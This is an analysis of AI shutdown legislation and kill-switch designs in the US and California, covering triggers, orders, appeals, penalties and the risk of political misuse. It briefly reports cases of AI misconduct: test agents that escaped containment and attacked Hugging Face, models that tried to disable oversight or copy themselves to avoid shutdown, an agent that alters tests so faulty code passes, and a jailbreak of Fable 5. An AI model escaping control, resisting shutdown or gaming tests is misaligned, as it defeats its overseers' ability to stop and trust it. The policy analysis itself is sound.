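A large AI service runs on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Officials therefore have to specify what to stop. The main choices range from one user's session to the training of a new model. Inference, in the fourth and fifth rows, means running a trained model to produce answers or actions.

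| Target | Who can usually stop it | What carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One session or agent | The company using the agent, or the provider | The same user's other sessions |
| One account | The provider | Everyone else's use, and any new account the user opens |
| One capability, such as running code | The provider | The model's other functions |
| Inference through one cloud service | The provider or the cloud company | The same model on other services |
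| All inference under the provider's control | The provider, with help from its cloud companies | Training, and copies held by others |
| Training | The developer or the data centre's owner | Earlier models already in use |

Some products already offer the narrower kinds of stop. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though this is the vendor's own claim.

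*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that the developer may not be the one able to stop an incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can close the account. If an agent has escaped and is running on somebody else's server, the owner of that server or its network connection may have to act. The paper proposes that officials first work out where an incident is coming from, then find the least disruptive measure that would end it and the organisation able to carry it out. In July the agents that attacked Hugging Face had taken over an outside server, so an order addressed only to OpenAI might not have cut off everything they were using.

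### Why downloaded models escape

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without contacting the developer. Those copies keep working if the developer shuts down its own service.

If 10,000 organisations had downloaded a model that turned out to be dangerous, and 99 percent of them complied with a government request to delete it, 100 copies would remain. Those copies would be enough for anyone who wanted to misuse the model, and their owners could make more. A government's last good opportunity to control such a model is therefore before it is published.

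Control over chips could recover some of this lost power. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Officials could then refuse to renew the authorisation of a data centre running a dangerous copy. The scheme would require the countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate, and it would not cover chips already sold. It would also give whoever issues the authorisations power over every other use of those chips.

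### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- it operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices
- it offers that technology to others, for example through a website or a programming interface
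- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, which would be necessary because the price of computing falls. A model that used $150 million of computing would drop below the threshold if prices halved, even though it was no less capable. The bill also exempts organisations that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

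The bill would require covered companies to have the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It doesn't explain how shutting the system down differs from stopping inference. A shutdown might also include stopping training or the company's internal use, which would make it much broader.

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue the binding rules, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. Companies could therefore have to build a shutdown mechanism before those standards were available. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not exclude copies outside the developer's control. A covered company that published its model's weights might be unable to comply unless the department took open weights into account when updating the definitions.

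The bill would direct the department to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling a capability, or moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version. The announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill would "establish" a framework of such measures, but under the bill's text the department could consider them and then require only the four basic abilities. Any emergency order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

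A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A model receives a million requests an hour, 200 of which are attempts to break into computers. Twelve accounts make 180 of those attempts.

| Measure | Attacks stopped each hour | Harmless requests lost each hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend the 12 accounts | 180 | Only those from the 12 accounts |
| Slow the whole service to a tenth | About 180 | About 900,000 |
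| Disable running code, which every attack needs and 150,000 harmless requests also use | 200 | 150,000 |
| Shut the model down | 200 | 999,800 |

Suspending the attackers' accounts stops as many attacks as slowing the whole service, with far less disruption. But the provider must first identify those accounts, and the attackers can open new ones. Slowing the whole service makes sense for an hour or two while investigators look for the accounts.

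### Triggers, orders and appeals

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
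- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires any harm, so officials could act on a near miss instead of waiting until ten people have died. However, the definition of loss of control is very broad. An agent that is asked to repair a program but instead alters the test so that the faulty program passes has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The bill lists more serious examples, including disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but does not limit the definition to them.

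This trigger depends on judgement, unlike the position limits that can stop a trading algorithm automatically. The bill sets no deadline for the department to decide.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model after it stops, but somebody has to guard a dangerous file. The department would verify the shutdown through audits, operating data, inspections or other forensic checks, rather than rely only on the company's confirmation, which could be mistaken. In July, OpenAI's staff believed they had stopped all work with a family of models, but found another version running six days later.

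The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions under which the secretary must lift one.

### The price of refusing

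A company that ignored an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The maximum for other violations, such as having no working switch, would be $2 million a day.

The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its AI, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum for defying an order is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, about $137 million a day, the maximum is around 15 percent of daily revenue. The two are equal at $7.3 billion a year:

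$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

Above that level, the penalty alone might not make it cheaper to obey. If an order covered one model that brought in $40 million a day, the company could ignore the order, pay the maximum penalty and still have $20 million left before running costs. But it would also risk a court injunction and the loss of customers, and the department could ask the attorney general to sue. Scaling the penalty to revenue would remove the problem.

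The bill also forgives minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This grace period is sensible for a missing form, but if a software fault stopped a shutdown mechanism from working during an emergency, the company might argue that it had 30 days to repair the fault without having broken the law. Congress could close this gap by excluding emergency orders from the grace period.

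### Testing the bill on the events its sponsors cite

Lieu's office said the bill addresses the problems behind two events, the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and the June cut-off of Anthropic's models, but its wording fits both poorly. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes the bill as arriving days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public, so the drafters probably did not have the break-in in mind.

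The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, with set tasks and a scoring program. On one reading, the whole event was structured testing, so the secretary could not have issued an order.

The opposite reading is based on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment. The agents left that environment when they reached the internet and attacked the real servers of Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. They had also pursued a goal OpenAI did not intend, which fits the definition of loss of control.

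The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the wording gives some support to the first. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, and a company facing $20 million a day would rely on that. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

Some exclusion for testing is reasonable because developers provoke models into misbehaving to find faults, and a company that risked a shutdown each time it found one might stop looking. But the exclusion also means that officials would learn of fewer early warnings. For example, a model sabotaging its own shutdown in a laboratory would not be a reportable incident under the bill.

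It is also unclear whether the bill reaches unreleased models, because it covers only companies that make "such technology" available to others. If the phrase refers to each model, a system that a developer uses only internally falls outside the bill. If it refers to the class of expensive AI systems, a company that sells one such system is covered for all of its systems in that class, including those it has not released. A research model was mainly responsible for the July attack, so an order might also have depended on which reading applied.

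The June case fits even less well. Researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model for hacking tasks. A model that does what a user asks has not sabotaged a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or pursued a goal of its own. Nobody reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage either. The bill would require companies to be able to block such users, but it would not clearly have let the secretary order the cut-off.

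A federal shutdown order, however well worded, would have come too late to help Hugging Face, which had blocked the agents a week before OpenAI linked them to the attack. OpenAI could already stop its test, but first had to notice that it should. The legal scholar Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that "self-serving hype" about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Monitoring would have helped more in July, though a shutdown power is still worth having for longer attacks.

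### The rival federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the more detailed shutdown power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put it forward the same month. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a model helping with weapons or evading control. The power would extend to unreleased models and training runs, with no exclusion for tests. It would cover any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue.

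This power has a much higher harm threshold than the AI Kill Switch Act. Officials could have applied the power to OpenAI's internal use in July, but only by showing an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and the known harm was far smaller.

An order would come in two stages. A provisional order could be based on a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. It could then ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on current facts. Every order would have to state what would end it, which the June letter to Anthropic did not do.

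An order would cover the model, modified versions of it and later models that a developer trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them on the forbidden activity. The order would not apply to an unconnected person who had downloaded the weights earlier and acted alone.

The maximum civil penalty is $10 million a day, half the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act, but a person who wilfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison might deter an executive at a very rich company more than either fine.

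A weakness of the bill is that a company generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary issued a final one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it could go to court at once. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length could begin and end without a judge considering whether the facts justified it.

### The newest proposals and where they stand

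California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that companies have independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Outside verification would help because nobody knows whether an untested shutdown switch works. The federal bill from Lieu and Moran requires the ability to stop a model but leaves routine testing of that ability to future rules.

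The California report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The cap would apply earlier than a shutdown, limiting how a company develops models before any model had caused an incident. The governor's announcement does not define an emergency, name the official who would declare one, or describe an appeal.

A day later, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would provide "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still collecting advice on the legal text.

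| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Trigger | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | House bill from July 2026; not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | House bill from July 2026; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A federal authority | Serious and immediate danger | Outline from November 2026; no bill text yet |
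| California report | The state | An emergency | Recommendations from November 2026; not law |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Governor Newsom also leaves office that month, so the next governor and the legislature will decide what happens to California's recommendations.

The proposals also differ on whether states should have such powers. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The list of blocked subjects does not include shutdown orders, so California might keep the power to issue them but lose the state reports and audits that would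 help it decide when to do so.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation in the title points to a limit on national powers. A British order could cut off British users, but it could not stop an American company from running the same model elsewhere.

### Teaching models to accept shutdown

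A shutdown mechanism is more reliable if the system does not resist it. In a statement that Lieu's office published with the bill, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that some advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves elsewhere to avoid shutdown.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above finishing the task, so an agent halfway through moving a company's files should stop when told to, even if stopping leaves the files in disarray.

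Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Training may fail to produce the behaviour the rule describes, so the shutdown switch must work even on a model that ignores the rule. The switch therefore has to be kept on equipment the model cannot reach.

### Political misuse and the replies to it

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it is dangerously unclear who could order a shutdown, what the order would stop and what would justify it. The federal bills name the official who decides. The objection is stronger against the AI Kill Switch Act's undefined "shut down" and broad concept of loss of control, and against the emergency that California has yet to specify.

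A vague trigger for shutdown orders makes political misuse easier. A government that disliked a company, or its chatbot's answers about an election, could look for a minor case of unintended behaviour and use it to justify a shutdown. With so many agents in use, it would probably find one. A court might eventually rule the order disproportionate, but the company could lose its customers in the meantime.

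This worry has some basis in recent events. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that saw a provisional shutdown order as retaliation might have to wait up to 45 days to argue this in court. The bill allows earlier constitutional challenges, but they appear to cover only the law itself and the secretary's authority under it, not the motive for a particular order.

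Supporters can reply that the government already has the power and that a statute would at least add rules. After the June order, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lieu said the government needs "clear authority and process".

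This reply works only if the new process replaces the old powers. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves export controls in place, so an official could choose whichever law had the weaker safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only federal way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, even for the president. An official could still try to avoid that procedure by giving a different reason, such as the risk of foreign laboratories copying the model.

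Another objection, made by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), is that the switch itself could cause a disaster. They also call policy inspired by science fiction bad policy. If a single set of credentials could stop a model everywhere, a hostile state could steal it and cut off hospitals and banks at the same moment. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and keeping the credentials offline would reduce this risk but slow the response by some minutes. The milder measures in Lieu and Moran's bill could require only one person's approval.

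Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes, which let it go fast. A hospital, for example, may be more willing to buy an agent that it can stop. But this supports the ability to shut a system down more than a government power to order the shutdown. The same is true of an AI Policy Institute poll cited by Lieu's office, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down.

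The danger of political misuse comes mainly from the power to order a shutdown, so Congress could require companies to build and test shutdown switches now and settle the rules for orders separately. Until it did, a company might refuse to use a working switch because a shutdown would be expensive, and officials would again have to search for an export rule. If Congress does create the power, it could take the expiry dates and written findings from the FRONTIER Act and the immediate access to a court from the AI Kill Switch Act. Officials could then stop a model the same day, but would have to defend the decision to a judge soon enough for the ruling to make a difference.
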